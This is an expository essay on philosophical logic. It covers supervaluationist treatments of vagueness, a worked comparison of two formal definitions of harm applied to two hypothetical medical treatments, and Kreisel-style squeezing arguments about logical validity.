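Conditional proof is the rule that if B follows from A, then "if A, then B" is true. Mathematicians use it whenever they suppose A, derive B, and conclude "if A, then B". Applied to the globally valid argument, the rule gives "If these 1,500 grains are a heap, they are definitely a heap". As we just saw, this is false when the cut is at 1,000 grains, so it isn't super-true, and conditional proof fails for global validity.

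Proof by cases fails more strikingly. "This is a heap" globally entails that the thing is either definitely a heap or definitely not one, and so does "this is not a heap". Since everything is either a heap or not, proof by cases would let us conclude that there are no borderline heaps. Contraposition and proof by contradiction fail for similar reasons.

The word "definitely" doesn't have to appear. Dorr (2005), in *Supervaluationism*, gives an example, adapted here to the cuts from 501 to 2,500. The argument "This is a heap, so it has at least 2,500 grains" is globally valid if we take the meaning of "heap" into account, because only piles of at least 2,500 grains are heaps on every cut. But the conditional "If this is a heap, it has at least 2,500 grains" is false of a pile of 1,500 grains when the cut is at 1,000.

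The philosopher Rosanna Keefe proposed weaker rules. If B follows from A, her version of conditional proof yields only "if definitely A, then B". Brian Weatherson objected that with these rules alone one can't even prove "if p, then p". Varzi prefers to define validity locally, which keeps every classical rule because "this is a heap, so it is definitely a heap" is then invalid. The derivation at the start of this section is safe because it also works locally, following the whole proof on one precisification at a time. A proof may safely move from "this act is harmful" to "this act is clearly harmful" when the first claim is an established premise, but not when it is only a supposition.

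### When it is unclear what is admissible

The range from 501 to 2,500 was made up. Nobody can give the real one, apparently because "admissible" is vague too. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Fine noted, for example, that a man may be a borderline case of a borderline case of baldness.

This makes some of the test's results borderline. The claim about dividing 10,000 grains fails on any cut above 5,000, so if it is unclear whether 5,001 is an admissible cut, it is unclear whether the claim is super-true. Proving a weaker claim often avoids the problem. If we start with 100,000 grains, one pile must hold at least 50,000, and a cut above that is clearly inadmissible.

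Which cutoffs are admissible hardly matters for claims that rest on penumbral connections. For example, adding a grain to a heap leaves a heap wherever the cutoff is set. This is a good reason to look for a proof that uses only these connections between words, even if a proof that uses a number is shorter.

Dorr thinks that supervaluationists can make sense of the test even if its central term, "admissible", is vague, without adding anything to their theory. "There is exactly one set of admissible precisifications" is true on every precisification of "admissible", although each picks out a different set, just as "some number is the smallest heap" is true on every precisification of "heap". We can therefore reason about admissible cuts in the ordinary way without knowing where they end. Fine's 1975 treatment was more elaborate. He considered ways of drawing a boundary, then ways of drawing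 the boundary of the acceptable boundaries, and so on, but admitted that our intuitions seem to run out after the second or third level.

Varzi traces a more technical difficulty with global validity to Crispin Wright and Delia Graff. It involves a row of piles that shrink so gradually that a definite heap never stands next to a definite non-heap. The same holds one level up, where a pile that is definitely definitely a heap never stands next to one that is definitely not definitely a heap, and so on for every level. For brevity, the row here has only four piles, of which the first is a heap and the fourth is not.

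If we may always add "definitely" to what is true, the fourth pile is definitely not a heap, so the third isn't definitely a heap. Adding "definitely" again, the third is definitely not definitely a heap, so the second isn't definitely definitely a heap. One more round shows that the first isn't definitely definitely definitely a heap. But the first pile is a heap, so adding "definitely" three times shows that it is definitely definitely definitely a heap, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a longer row, with more rounds. The contradiction depends on the step from "A" to "definitely A", which isn't locally valid, so it is another reason to follow Varzi and check proofs one precisification at a time.

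### Truths without a true instance

The philosopher David Sanford and others found it hard to believe that some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap when no particular number is. Braun and Sider (2007) press the same objection in *Vague, So Untrue*. They say that ordinarily, if "some number is such-and-such" is true, then it is true of some particular number, and if "A or B" is true, then A is true or B is true. Super-truth breaks both rules. For example, on the supervaluationist view, it is true that a patch on the border between pink and red is pink or red, but it is neither true that it is pink nor true that it is red.

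Fine answered by comparing vagueness to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing. "John went to the bank" is true if "bank" means the side of a river but false if it means a place that keeps money. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true in both senses, so it seems right to accept it, although neither half is true in both. Dorr adds that such sentences sound wrong because they lead people to ask "Which is it?" That question has no good answer, so people avoid saying such sentences even if they are true.

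Braun and Sider give a case where the sentence sounds better. The villain Goldfinger makes James Bond draw a card to decide how he will die. If it is red, a bull will gore him, and if it is pink, he must drink poison. Bond is a skilled bullfighter and has the antidote. The card is on the border between red and pink, and Bond is relieved, reasoning that it is one or the other and he will survive either way. Braun and Sider don't accept that the sentence is strictly true, but Bond's reasoning seems sound, and the test allows exactly this kind of reasoning.

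The objection still matters in practice, because people often want an existence theorem in order to find the thing that exists. Suppose someone proves that there is a mechanical rule that sorts all piles correctly into heaps and non-heaps. This is true on every cut, since one can always count the grains and compare the total with the cut. But no single rule is correct on every cut, so a clerk who had to sort piles of wheat couldn't use the theorem, even though it is super-true. For an existence theorem, one should therefore also ask whether the same thing would work on every precisification.

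### Whether precise words keep their old meaning

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, attack the idea of a precisification itself. Al has hair on one-ninth of his head, and they assume that nothing settles whether such a man is bald. They argue that no discovery about the world or about English could show that he is definitely bald, so it is part of the concept of baldness that men like Al are borderline cases. Supervaluationists insist that a precisification must respect conceptual truths, such as that nothing is both pink and red. But every precisification makes "Al is bald" either true or false, and so violates the conceptual truth about men like him.

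Fine had already argued that the ways one could make a word more precise are part of its meaning, so that sharpening "bald" develops its meaning without replacing it. In a further reply that Varzi mentions, Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin argue that a precisification needn't reflect everything about a word's meaning, because some features of a vague language belong to the whole set of precisifications and not to any one of them. Al's being a borderline case would be such a feature, since it consists in his counting as bald on some precisifications and not on others.

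A result in Dorr's notes makes the test depend less on this dispute. The result requires only that whatever follows from definite truths by classical logic is also definitely true. Given that assumption, there are consistent sets of sentences, each containing every sentence or its negation, such that the definite truths are exactly the sentences that belong to all the sets. We can use these sets as precisifications to keep track of what follows from what, even if none of them gives the ordinary meaning of "bald".

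Fodor and Lepore also point out that one can stipulate almost anything for a purpose, which supervaluationists can accept. A government can decide that ketchup counts as a vegetable in school lunches, or that married men who live apart from their wives count as bachelors in a census. These decisions may be acceptable as stipulations, but they conflict with clear cases, so they aren't admissible precisifications. A committee's adoption of a definition of harm therefore doesn't show that a theorem proved from it is true of harm on even one way of making the ordinary word precise.

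### Whether super-truth is truth

Braun and Sider accept most of the supervaluationist's machinery but deny that super-truth is truth. Their view, which they call semantic nihilism, is that a sentence is true only if it has a single exact meaning. A sentence containing "heap" has many candidate meanings and nothing selects one of them, so it is neither true nor false, even if it says that a million grains make a heap. They call a sentence approximately true if it is true on all the candidates. Speakers normally ignore vagueness, and this does no harm as long as what they say is approximately true. Braun and Sider admit that almost every sentence of their own paper is therefore untrue, and they defend writing it on the same grounds.

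One of their arguments starts from a principle that seems to belong to the meaning of "true": "The patch is red" is true if and only if the patch is red. Suppose again that the patch is on the border. If truth is super-truth, the first half of the principle is false, because the sentence isn't true on every precisification. The second half is true on some precisifications, and on those the two halves don't match. So the principle isn't super-true, although supervaluationists usually pride themselves on preserving truths that hold in virtue of meaning. Dorr points out that using "true" in a weaker sense keeps the principle. But then every borderline sentence is either true or false, though it is indefinite which.

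In *Vagueness and Relative Truth*, Iacona sums up nihilism as supervaluationism without super-truth. On this view, truth is always relative to a precisification, and an argument is valid if it is locally valid. The derivation at the start of this section still works without changes, because it doesn't use the claim that super-truth is truth. A nihilist would take the first result to mean only that the theorem is true on every precisification.

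Nihilists may still disagree with supervaluationists about what one should say. Braun and Sider don't think every approximately true sentence is fit to assert. "Adding a grain to a heap leaves a heap" is fine, since nobody needs to think about vagueness to accept it. But "Some number of grains is the smallest heap" makes people look for the number, so they can no longer ignore the vagueness of "heap". For a theorem of this second kind, it is better to report the precise version, even if the theorem has passed the test.

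### Fine's change of view

Fine advocated supervaluationism in 1975 but later gave it up. In *The possibility of vagueness* (2017), he proposes an approach that he says differs from his earlier one, partly because it treats vagueness as global. Carmichael's *Review of Vagueness* explains the idea with Fine's comparison to stepping stones. A row of stones can be uneven although no single stone is. Similarly, the vagueness of "heap" belongs to the whole series of piles, and no pile is indeterminate by itself.

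The new view has a weaker logic. According to *Global Indeterminacy* (2008), a report of a talk by Fine, we can no longer infer B from A and "not both A and not-B". For example, we can accept that 1,000 grains are a heap, and that it isn't the case that 1,000 grains are a heap while 999 are not, without having to conclude that 999 grains are a heap. So we can say, as most people would like to, that there is no sharp boundary, and the sorites argument fails at its first step.

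Anyone who agrees with the later Fine can't use the test as it stands, because it assumes that classical steps lead from truths to truths, so only the premises need checking. On his new view the steps need checking too, and the proof that there is a smallest heap would probably fail. But *Fine on the Possibility of Vagueness* (2023) shows that if we add to the new logic any negation that obeys proof by contradiction, we can prove that indeterminacy of the kind Fine wants is impossible. Mathematicians use such a negation constantly, so it is hard to see how one could apply the new logic to their theorems without allowing this proof.

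### If the word has a hidden boundary

Epistemicists such as Williamson think that "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover, so only one precisification is correct. They can still use the test, but for them it checks whether the theorem holds under every precisification that we can't rule out as the correct one. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, suggest calling a precisification epistemically admissible if one could reasonably believe that it fits the meaning of the word.

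For an epistemicist, if the correct definition of "heap" is among the candidates, a claim that is true on all of them is true of heaps, and we can know it without knowing where the boundary is. A claim that is true on only some of them is either true or false of heaps, but the proof doesn't tell us which. So if a proof works only when a heap must have at least 1,000 grains, an epistemicist still doesn't know whether its conclusion is true of heaps, whereas a supervaluationist would say that there is nothing more to know. Epistemicists can also easily accept that there is a smallest heap, because they think some particular number of grains is the minimum, though we will never find out which.

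Epistemicists do run a risk that supervaluationists avoid. For a supervaluationist, an admissible cut is one that the meaning of the word allows, and no further fact could show that the real boundary lies elsewhere. An epistemicist might reasonably believe that the boundary lies between 501 and 2,500 and be wrong. A claim that holds on all 2,000 cuts, such as the one about dividing 10,000 grains, could then be false. Claims that hold on every possible cut, such as the one about adding a grain, don't carry this risk.

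### Measuring the share of precisifications

The test puts "999 grains are not a heap" in the same class as "the smallest heap has 1,000 grains", although the first is true on three-quarters of the cuts and the second on only one. Iacona and Iaquinto propose measuring the difference. They weight each precisification by how admissible it is, with the weights adding up to 1. The value of a sentence is the sum of the weights of the precisifications on which it is true.

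If our 2,000 cuts have equal weight, "999 grains are not a heap" has a value of about 0.75, and the claim about dividing 1,999 grains has a value of 0.25. A super-true sentence has a value of 1 and a super-false one has a value of 0. We can read the values as degrees of truth, or as credibility, meaning how far it is rational to accept the sentence. The second reading suits epistemicists, who can say that the claim about 1,999 grains deserves a credibility of 0.25 even though it is either true or false. It also suits nihilists. Iacona and Iaquinto argue that "a man of 1.90 metres is tall" seems closer to the truth than "a man of 1.75 metres is tall", and that the all-or-nothing notion of approximate truth can't express this.

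The values behave like probabilities. The value of "A or B" is the value of A plus the value of B, minus the value of "A and B". This preserves penumbral connections, which older theories of degrees of truth do not. Those theories usually give "A and B" the lower of the two values. If a man drifting off to sleep is awake to degree 0.5 and asleep to degree 0.5, they make him "awake and asleep" to degree 0.5. On the new proposal the value is 0, because no admissible precisification makes him both.

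Iacona and Iaquinto also adapt a rule about uncertain premises from the philosophers Ernest Adams and Dorothy Edgington. In a valid argument, the conclusion can't fall short of 1 by more than the premises do in total. So if a proof uses three premises that are nearly super-true, each with a value of 0.98, the theorem has a value of at least 0.94.

The sorites has many such premises. "If 1,000 grains are a heap, so are 999" is false only when the cut is exactly 1,000, so its value is 0.9995. Each of the 2,000 steps from 2,500 down to 501 has this same value, so each falls short of 1 by 0.0005, and the shortfalls add up to 1. The rule therefore allows the conclusion that one grain is a heap to have a value of 0, which it does. This is why one can't treat every premise with a value of 0.9995 as true and keep reasoning from them.

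Requiring truth on every precisification is partly a choice. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) compare the problem to combining several people's judgments into one verdict, and work out which general conditions lead to supervaluationism and which lead to its rivals. Supervaluationism requires unanimity, while one rival, subvaluationism, requires truth on at least one precisification. Unanimity has a clear advantage for anyone who wants to prove further results from a theorem, because if the premises of a classical proof are true on every precisification, so is the conclusion, however many premises there are.

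The weak point of the new proposal is the source of its weights. Suppose that cuts up to 1,000 deserve twice the weight of higher ones. The value of the claim about 1,999 grains then rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and nothing about the word "heap" seems to settle which figure is right. Iacona and Iaquinto acknowledge that their weights are exact while the ordinary notion of admissibility is not, so they don't claim to have solved the problem of higher-order vagueness. Weights would be even harder to assign for a word such as "harm", whose rival definitions differ in kind and not just in a numerical cutoff. For such words, naming the definitions on which a theorem fails is more informative than estimating their share.

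## Worked example: two medical treatments under rival definitions of harm

A claim is easy to check against two rival definitions of "harm" published in 2022, because their authors applied them to the same two medical treatments.

The example comes from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022). A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 has a 60 per cent chance of curing a patient and otherwise does nothing. Treatment 2 has an 80 per cent chance of curing a patient and a 20 per cent chance of killing them. With either treatment, 20 per cent of patients die. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after taking it would have lived without it.

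Survival rates alone can't show this. We also need to know what would have happened to each patient under the other options, which requires a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations that says what would happen if we set any variable to another value. In this model, three facts settle a patient's fate: whether they would recover untreated (half would), whether treatment 1 has no effect on them (40 per cent) and whether they are allergic to treatment 2 (20 per cent). Richens and colleagues assume that these facts are independent. Out of 100 patients, we then expect:

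| | Not allergic to treatment 2 | Allergic to treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover untreated | 40 | 10 |
| Would die untreated, but treatment 1 cures them | 24 | 6 |
| Would die untreated, and treatment 1 has no effect | 16 | 4 |

The 20 patients in the bottom row die if they take treatment 1, and the 20 in the right-hand column die if they take treatment 2.

### Harm as a loss compared with a default action

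Many philosophers hold that an action harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues make this precise by comparing the action with a particular default action, such as giving no treatment. Let U be the person's utility (how good an outcome is for them), and let Y_ā be the outcome that the default action ā would have produced. If action a led to outcome y, its harm is

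h(a, y) = the sum over y* of P(Y_ā = y* given a and y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)).

This is the loss we should expect the person to have suffered compared with the default. The "max" leaves out cases where the default would have been worse, which count as benefits. We find the expected harm before acting by averaging h over the possible outcomes. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability that the patient dies but would have lived under the default.

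With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone it fails to save would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.10, because the ten allergic patients would have recovered untreated.

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Treatment 1 saves 30 patients and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 40 and harms 10, so both increase the number of survivors by 30. To prefer treatment 1, a decision-maker has to give harm extra weight. Richens and colleagues do this by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures aversion to harm. They applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole based on clinical trials. A dose lower than the one that works best on average could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only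 2 per cent of the effect.

### Harm as causing an outcome below a default utility

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue that we can't define harm just by asking what would have happened otherwise. They discuss an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, yet it plainly harmed him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

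Their definition has two main conditions. Let u(o) be the utility of the actual outcome o, and let d be a default utility. Action a harms a person if

1. u(o) < d, and
2. for some alternative action a′ and better outcome o′, doing a rather than a′ caused o rather than o′.

For "caused", the paper uses a definition developed by Halpern. Doing a rather than a′ caused o rather than o′ if we can hold some other variables at their actual values and the outcome would then have been o′ with a′ in place of a. If we hold nothing fixed, this is the ordinary "but-for" test of whether the outcome would have been different but for the action. In Batman's case, we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. If we then take away the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

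The default utility addresses a different problem, how to distinguish harm from a failure to benefit. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no clubs, so the first condition fails. They think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues treat such cases in much the same way, by changing the default action. A shop assistant who keeps clubs that Bob has already paid for harms him, because the default is to hand them over.

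### Counting the harmed patients

Both definitions leave choices to the user. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, we can take any of the three options as the default action. Under the causal definition, we can set the default utility at survival, but we still have to decide which alternatives to consider. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. Whether this counts as harm depends partly on whether we think Veronica could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm.

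| Definition | Comparison | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | No treatment as the default | 0 | 0.10 |
| Counterfactual | Treatment 1 as the default | 0 | 0.16 |
| Counterfactual | Treatment 2 as the default | 0.16 | 0 |
| Causal | No treatment as the only alternative | 0 | 0.20 |
| Causal | All three options open | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The first row contains the figures Richens and colleagues published. The last row agrees with *Quantifying Harm* (2022), in which Beckers and colleagues extend their definition to amounts of harm. The other rows follow from the table of patients. If treatment 1 is the default, treatment 2 harms the 10 + 6 allergic patients who would have lived with treatment 1. If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 harms the 16 patients in the bottom row who aren't allergic.

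On the causal definition, treatment 2 harms all 20 allergic patients. Ten of them would have died of the disease anyway, but the drug killed them first. We can therefore hold fixed that the disease didn't kill them, as we did with the cannonball. Treatment 1 causes no deaths compared with no treatment, because the patients it fails to help die of the disease either way. If treatment 2 is also an alternative, treatment 1 harms the 16 patients whom treatment 2 would have saved.

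Some of these figures depend on the assumption that the allergy is independent of the other two facts. If every allergic patient would have recovered untreated, the 0.10 in the first row would rise to 0.20, and if none would have, it would fall to 0. The three figures of 0.16 could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.20, but they would remain equal because 20 patients die under each treatment, so as many die only with treatment 1 as die only with treatment 2. The zeros and the two figures of 0.20 don't depend on how the allergy is distributed.

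"Treatment 2 is the more harmful" is true on four rows and false on the third. "At least one of the treatments harms someone" is true on all five, though this also relies on the independence assumption. If the medical facts were different and no allergic patient would have recovered untreated, neither treatment would harm anyone on the first row, even with the meaning of "harm" unchanged.

### Allergic reactions and clinical guidelines

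The claim that treatment 2 is more harmful fails only on the version that makes treatment 2 the default. If these five versions are the only candidates, the claim is super-true only if that version is inadmissible.

Beckers and colleagues raise a similar case as an objection to the other definition. A doctor prescribes a medicine, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. Beckers and colleagues think the most obvious default is what the doctor did, and they note that Richens and colleagues themselves mentioned following clinical guidelines as a possible default. An action can't be worse than itself, so under the definition, with this default, the doctor did no harm.

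Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for comparison and needn't be what the doctor ought to do. When we ask whether the medicine harmed the patient, we want to know what the medicine did, so we should compare it with no treatment, even if the guidelines recommend the medicine. The guidelines are a suitable baseline for other questions. For example, if they require treatment 1 and a doctor gives no treatment, we can ask whether the patient would have survived with proper care.

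Ten of the 100 patients would have recovered by themselves but die of an allergic reaction to treatment 2. Both sides agree that the medicine harms such a patient, yet the third row counts none of the ten as harmed. I think this rules out the third row as an account of what people mean by "harm" when they mention no baseline. Treatment 2 is more harmful on every remaining row.

The third row is still useful. Suppose the guidelines require treatment 2, but a doctor gives treatment 1 and the patient dies. A court might want to know whether the patient would have lived with treatment 2, as 16 of the 20 who die after treatment 1 would have. A proof that treatment 2 is more harmful in the ordinary sense wouldn't help the court decide.

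Richens and colleagues go further and argue that, in general, we can't say whether an action was harmful without a baseline, just as we can't say whether a treatment was effective without a comparison. On this view, the first three rows are answers to different questions and can all be right. That is plausible for the court, but a patient who asks whether a drug is harmful is usually comparing it with the obvious alternative of not taking it.

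We could also combine the but-for test with a comparison to all three options. The treatments would then tie at 0.16, because treatment 2 would no longer be responsible for the four patients who die whatever they take. But the drug kills those four patients, just as the heart attack killed Batman. If preemption is a clear case of harm, this version is inadmissible too. The same objection applies to the first two rows, which leave out allergic patients who would have died anyway. Counting those patients would only increase treatment 2's figure in those rows, so the result of the comparison would not change.

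### Objections to the causal definition

Richens and colleagues argue that the causal definition counts harmless actions as harmful. In one of their examples, a soldier is drowning and his officer has a duty to help. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the soldier would have lived had the officer attempted the rescue. The officer's decision therefore counts as a cause of the death, and as harm, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

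The treatments raise the same problem. Four patients die whichever option they take. With treatment 1, they die of the disease. Suppose treatment 2 would cure their disease but kill them through an allergic reaction. If we hold fixed that no allergic reaction killed them and imagine that they took treatment 2 instead, they live. Treatment 1 then harms them too, and the last row becomes a tie at 0.20. The figure of 0.16 is right only if treatment 2 has no effect on the disease in allergic patients. It is hard to believe that the harm treatment 1 does depends on whether treatment 2 would cure the disease in patients it would kill anyway.

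Another of their examples concerns the default utility. Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, and she keeps them. Neither knows that Eve plans to rob Bob and would be deterred if he were holding a club. The robbery has to count as harm, so the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Alice could have prevented the robbery by giving him the clubs, so by the same standard she harmed him too. Richens and colleagues avoid this by choosing a separate default action for each person.

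Their own definition, however, must be modified to handle preemption. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left him alone. To count the robbery as harm, they introduce a version that ignores some of the paths by which an action affects the outcome, in this case the effect of Alice's robbery on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get the desired answer, and that choosing paths requires a more principled method.

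Neither definition settles every case without further judgement. The causal definition needs a default utility and a list of alternatives, and the counterfactual one needs a default action and sometimes a choice of paths. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people may disagree about the default utility, and think it useful that their definition shows what the disagreement is about. Anyone who proves a theorem using either definition has to state these choices, because a result proved with one default may be false with another.

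### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores an action by what was done, the circumstances and what happened, but not by what would have happened otherwise. Survival rates are an example, as are the rewards used in standard machine learning. Using their definition of harm, they prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make pursuing it "strictly harmful", meaning that someone pursuing it may choose an action even though another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

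If the two treatments swapped their effects, treatment 1 would kill 20 per cent of patients and treatment 2 would never kill anyone, but the survival rates would stay the same. A factual objective would therefore give each treatment the same score before and after the swap, even if it penalised deaths after one treatment more heavily. If it favours treatment 1, it leads to the wrong choice after the swap, and if it favours treatment 2, it leads to the wrong choice before. If the scores are equal, it permits the wrong choice in both situations.

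The general proof starts with a default action and two other actions, all with the same expected utility. If the two other actions differ in harm, the proof mixes the more harmful one with the default until their harms match. It then changes which people do badly under one of the two actions while keeping every outcome rate the same, which can raise or lower that action's harm. The objective's values don't change, so it ranks the two actions the same way before and after the change and must be wrong in one of the two cases.

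The proof relies on three features of the definition:

- Harm depends on what would have happened to the same person under the default, which outcome rates don't reveal.
- The default action itself has zero harm.
- Each action is compared only with the default, so changing the harm of one needn't change the harm of another.

It also assumes that in each situation some people could do better under one action and some under another, meaning that the best outcome of either action beats the worst outcome of the other. The agent must choose between the two actions that aren't the default. Without this restriction, an objective that always selected the default would never be strictly harmful, even if many people died as a result.

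Richens and colleagues say that using the causal definition would rule out this theorem. Their proof does fail for the version with all three options open, since the harm of each treatment then depends on whom the other options would have saved. Giving no treatment also causes harm on that version, to 46 of the 100 patients (all but four of the 50 who die). But the argument about swapping the treatments still works, because it requires only that the two treatments differ in harm and that swapping their effects also swaps their amounts of harm. The conclusion therefore holds for this pair of treatments on the first, fourth and fifth rows of the table. On the second and third rows, one treatment is the default and has zero harm both before and after the swap, so an objective that always chose it would never be strictly harmful.

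The theorem is an existence result. For it to hold for the ordinary concept of harm, whatever the definition counts as harm in the situations that the proof constructs must also be harm in the ordinary sense. This condition is met when the default is no treatment, because people who die after a treatment but would have lived without it are clearly harmed. The theorem shows that no factual objective can rule out such situations, but it doesn't show that they are common or that a given system will meet one.

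Collecting more survival data also isn't enough to repair a factual objective. In the example, survival rates of 50 per cent without treatment and 80 per cent with it are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.20, compared with no treatment. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when nobody knows the true causal model. This limit is either the share of patients who would survive untreated or the share who die after treatment, whichever is smaller. It is 0.20 for both treatments, so it is a safe estimate but can't be used to tell which treatment is better.

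In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply the counterfactual definition to AI systems. They define the expected harm of a system's decision according to the model of the world that guides its behaviour. They cite both definitions, but their formula compares the decision with a baseline, as the one from Richens and colleagues does. They conclude that an observer can use the system's behaviour to narrow down this expected harm but not to determine it exactly.

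### Splitting harm in two

Bradley drew a more radical conclusion from cases like Batman's. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved concepts. For the two treatments, we could follow his advice by reporting how many patients the drug kills and how many of those would otherwise have lived. Someone choosing a treatment would lose little. But a court can't drop the word "harm" from a law it has to apply, and Beckers and colleagues note that a proposal for the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

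A less drastic repair is to split the concept of harm. Richens and colleagues distinguish an action's total harm, which includes all its effects, from its direct harm, which leaves out effects along certain causal paths. They support this distinction with two stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two stories have the same causal structure, and in both Bob ends up better off than if Alice had done nothing. Yet most of us would say Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him, while many would say she didn't harm him by shooting him.

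No formula that uses only the causal structure and the utilities can give both answers. If we split harm into direct and total harm, Alice does direct harm in both stories and total harm in neither, so we have to decide which kind matters in each. Richens and colleagues choose direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture. This is a sensible reading, but it relies on Alice's reasons, which aren't part of the formula.

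Beckers and colleagues make a similar distinction between harm and strict harm. Harm is strict only if the alternative wouldn't actually have led to something worse. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, is slightly injured. If it had done nothing, he would have been badly injured. If these were the only options, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If we add that option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The distinction separates whether the car injured Bob from whether it had a better option, but it doesn't settle which options the car had.

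Distinguishing total harm from direct harm explains why the two definitions disagree about treatment 2. Compared with no treatment, its total harm is 0.10, because ten patients die who would otherwise have lived. Its direct harm is 0.20 if we ignore that some of the patients the drug kills would otherwise have died of the disease. When no treatment is the only comparison, the counterfactual definition gives the first figure and the causal definition gives the second. Treatment 1 has neither kind of harm on that comparison.

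A family that wants to know whether the drug killed their relative is asking about direct harm. A health service needs to know total harm to count the patients who would have been better off without the drug. If a theorem uses only one of these concepts, its author should say which, since a limit of 0.10 on total harm would still allow the drug to kill twice as many people.

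## Showing that an informal notion has one precise counterpart: computability

Rival definitions of harm gave different counts of harmed patients, and only further argument about cases could narrow the choice. In the 1930s, logicians defined computation in several very different ways, but their definitions agreed. This agreement is one reason people accept Turing's theorem as a fact about mechanical methods in general and not only about his machines. A stronger kind of argument aims to show that an informal notion and a precise one apply to exactly the same things.

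### Squeezing a notion between two definitions

The logician Georg Kreisel introduced this kind of argument in the 1960s, and philosophers now call it a squeezing argument. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith 2010) sets out its general form. Let I be the informal notion, and let S and N be two precise ones.

1. Everything that is S is I.
2. Everything that is I is N.
3. Everything that is N is S.

Line 1 makes S a sufficient condition for I, and line 2 makes N a necessary one. We have to argue for these two lines informally, but line 3 relates two precise notions, so it can be a theorem. If something is I, then it is N by line 2, and therefore S by line 3. Since everything that is S is also I by line 1, the three notions apply to the same things, even though nobody has defined I.

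The first two lines are easy to satisfy by themselves. For example, a million grains are enough for a heap, and a heap needs at least two grains. But line 3 is then false, because 1,500 grains meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. When all three lines hold, S and I apply to exactly the same things, so a theorem about which things are S also holds for I. In supervaluationist terms, if line 3 holds and the first two lines are true on every admissible precisification of I, then every such precisification draws the boundary in the same place.

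### Logical validity

Kreisel's own example was logical validity. Roughly, a sentence is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical words mean and whatever objects it is about. "Either everything is green or something isn't" is valid in this sense. Textbooks make this notion precise by defining a valid sentence as one that is true in every model, where a model is a set of objects together with an interpretation of the sentence's names and predicates.

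This definition might be too broad. Mathematicians sometimes reason about all sets at once, and on the standard theory there is no set of all sets. So a sentence could conceivably be true in every model but false of the sets as a whole. In *On the methodology of informal rigour*, Dean and Kurokawa (2021) reconstruct how Kreisel ruled this out for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" applied to objects. He took S to be derivability by the usual rules and N to be truth in every model.

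Derivable sentences are valid because the rules lead only from truths to truths, whatever the sentences are about. Valid sentences are true in every model because models are among the things a sentence can be about. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem, which says that every first-order sentence true in all models is derivable. So a sentence true in every model has a derivation, and it must therefore also be true when it is about all the sets together.

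Weakening N can make the second line even harder to doubt. Smith requires only that a valid argument have no counterexample among the natural numbers, and the completeness theorem still shows that every such argument can be derived. Dean and Kurokawa add that the theorem's proof needs very little set theory. Kreisel thought this made the argument more conclusive than one that relied on exotic assumptions about sets. The method doesn't extend to second-order logic, which also generalises over properties of objects, because no mechanical set of rules can derive all of its valid sentences.

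The philosopher Hartry Field took the squeezing argument to cover the intuitive notion of validity, but Smith doubts that there is a single such notion. "The cup contains some water, so it contains H2O molecules" can't have a true premise and a false conclusion, yet people may disagree about whether it is valid. They also disagree about whether everything follows from a contradiction. Smith distinguishes our initial, mixed ideas about validity from a sharper but still informal notion, on which validity depends only on an argument's form and on preserving truth. The squeezing argument works for this sharper notion. Someone who thinks that premises must be relevant to their conclusion would sharpen the initial ideas differently.

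Carnap held that an explication can't be right or wrong, because the old concept is inexact. Squeezing arguments suggest an exception when we have already sharpened a notion informally. There can then be a fact about what the notion applies to, even though our description of it still sounds vague.

### What a clerk can compute

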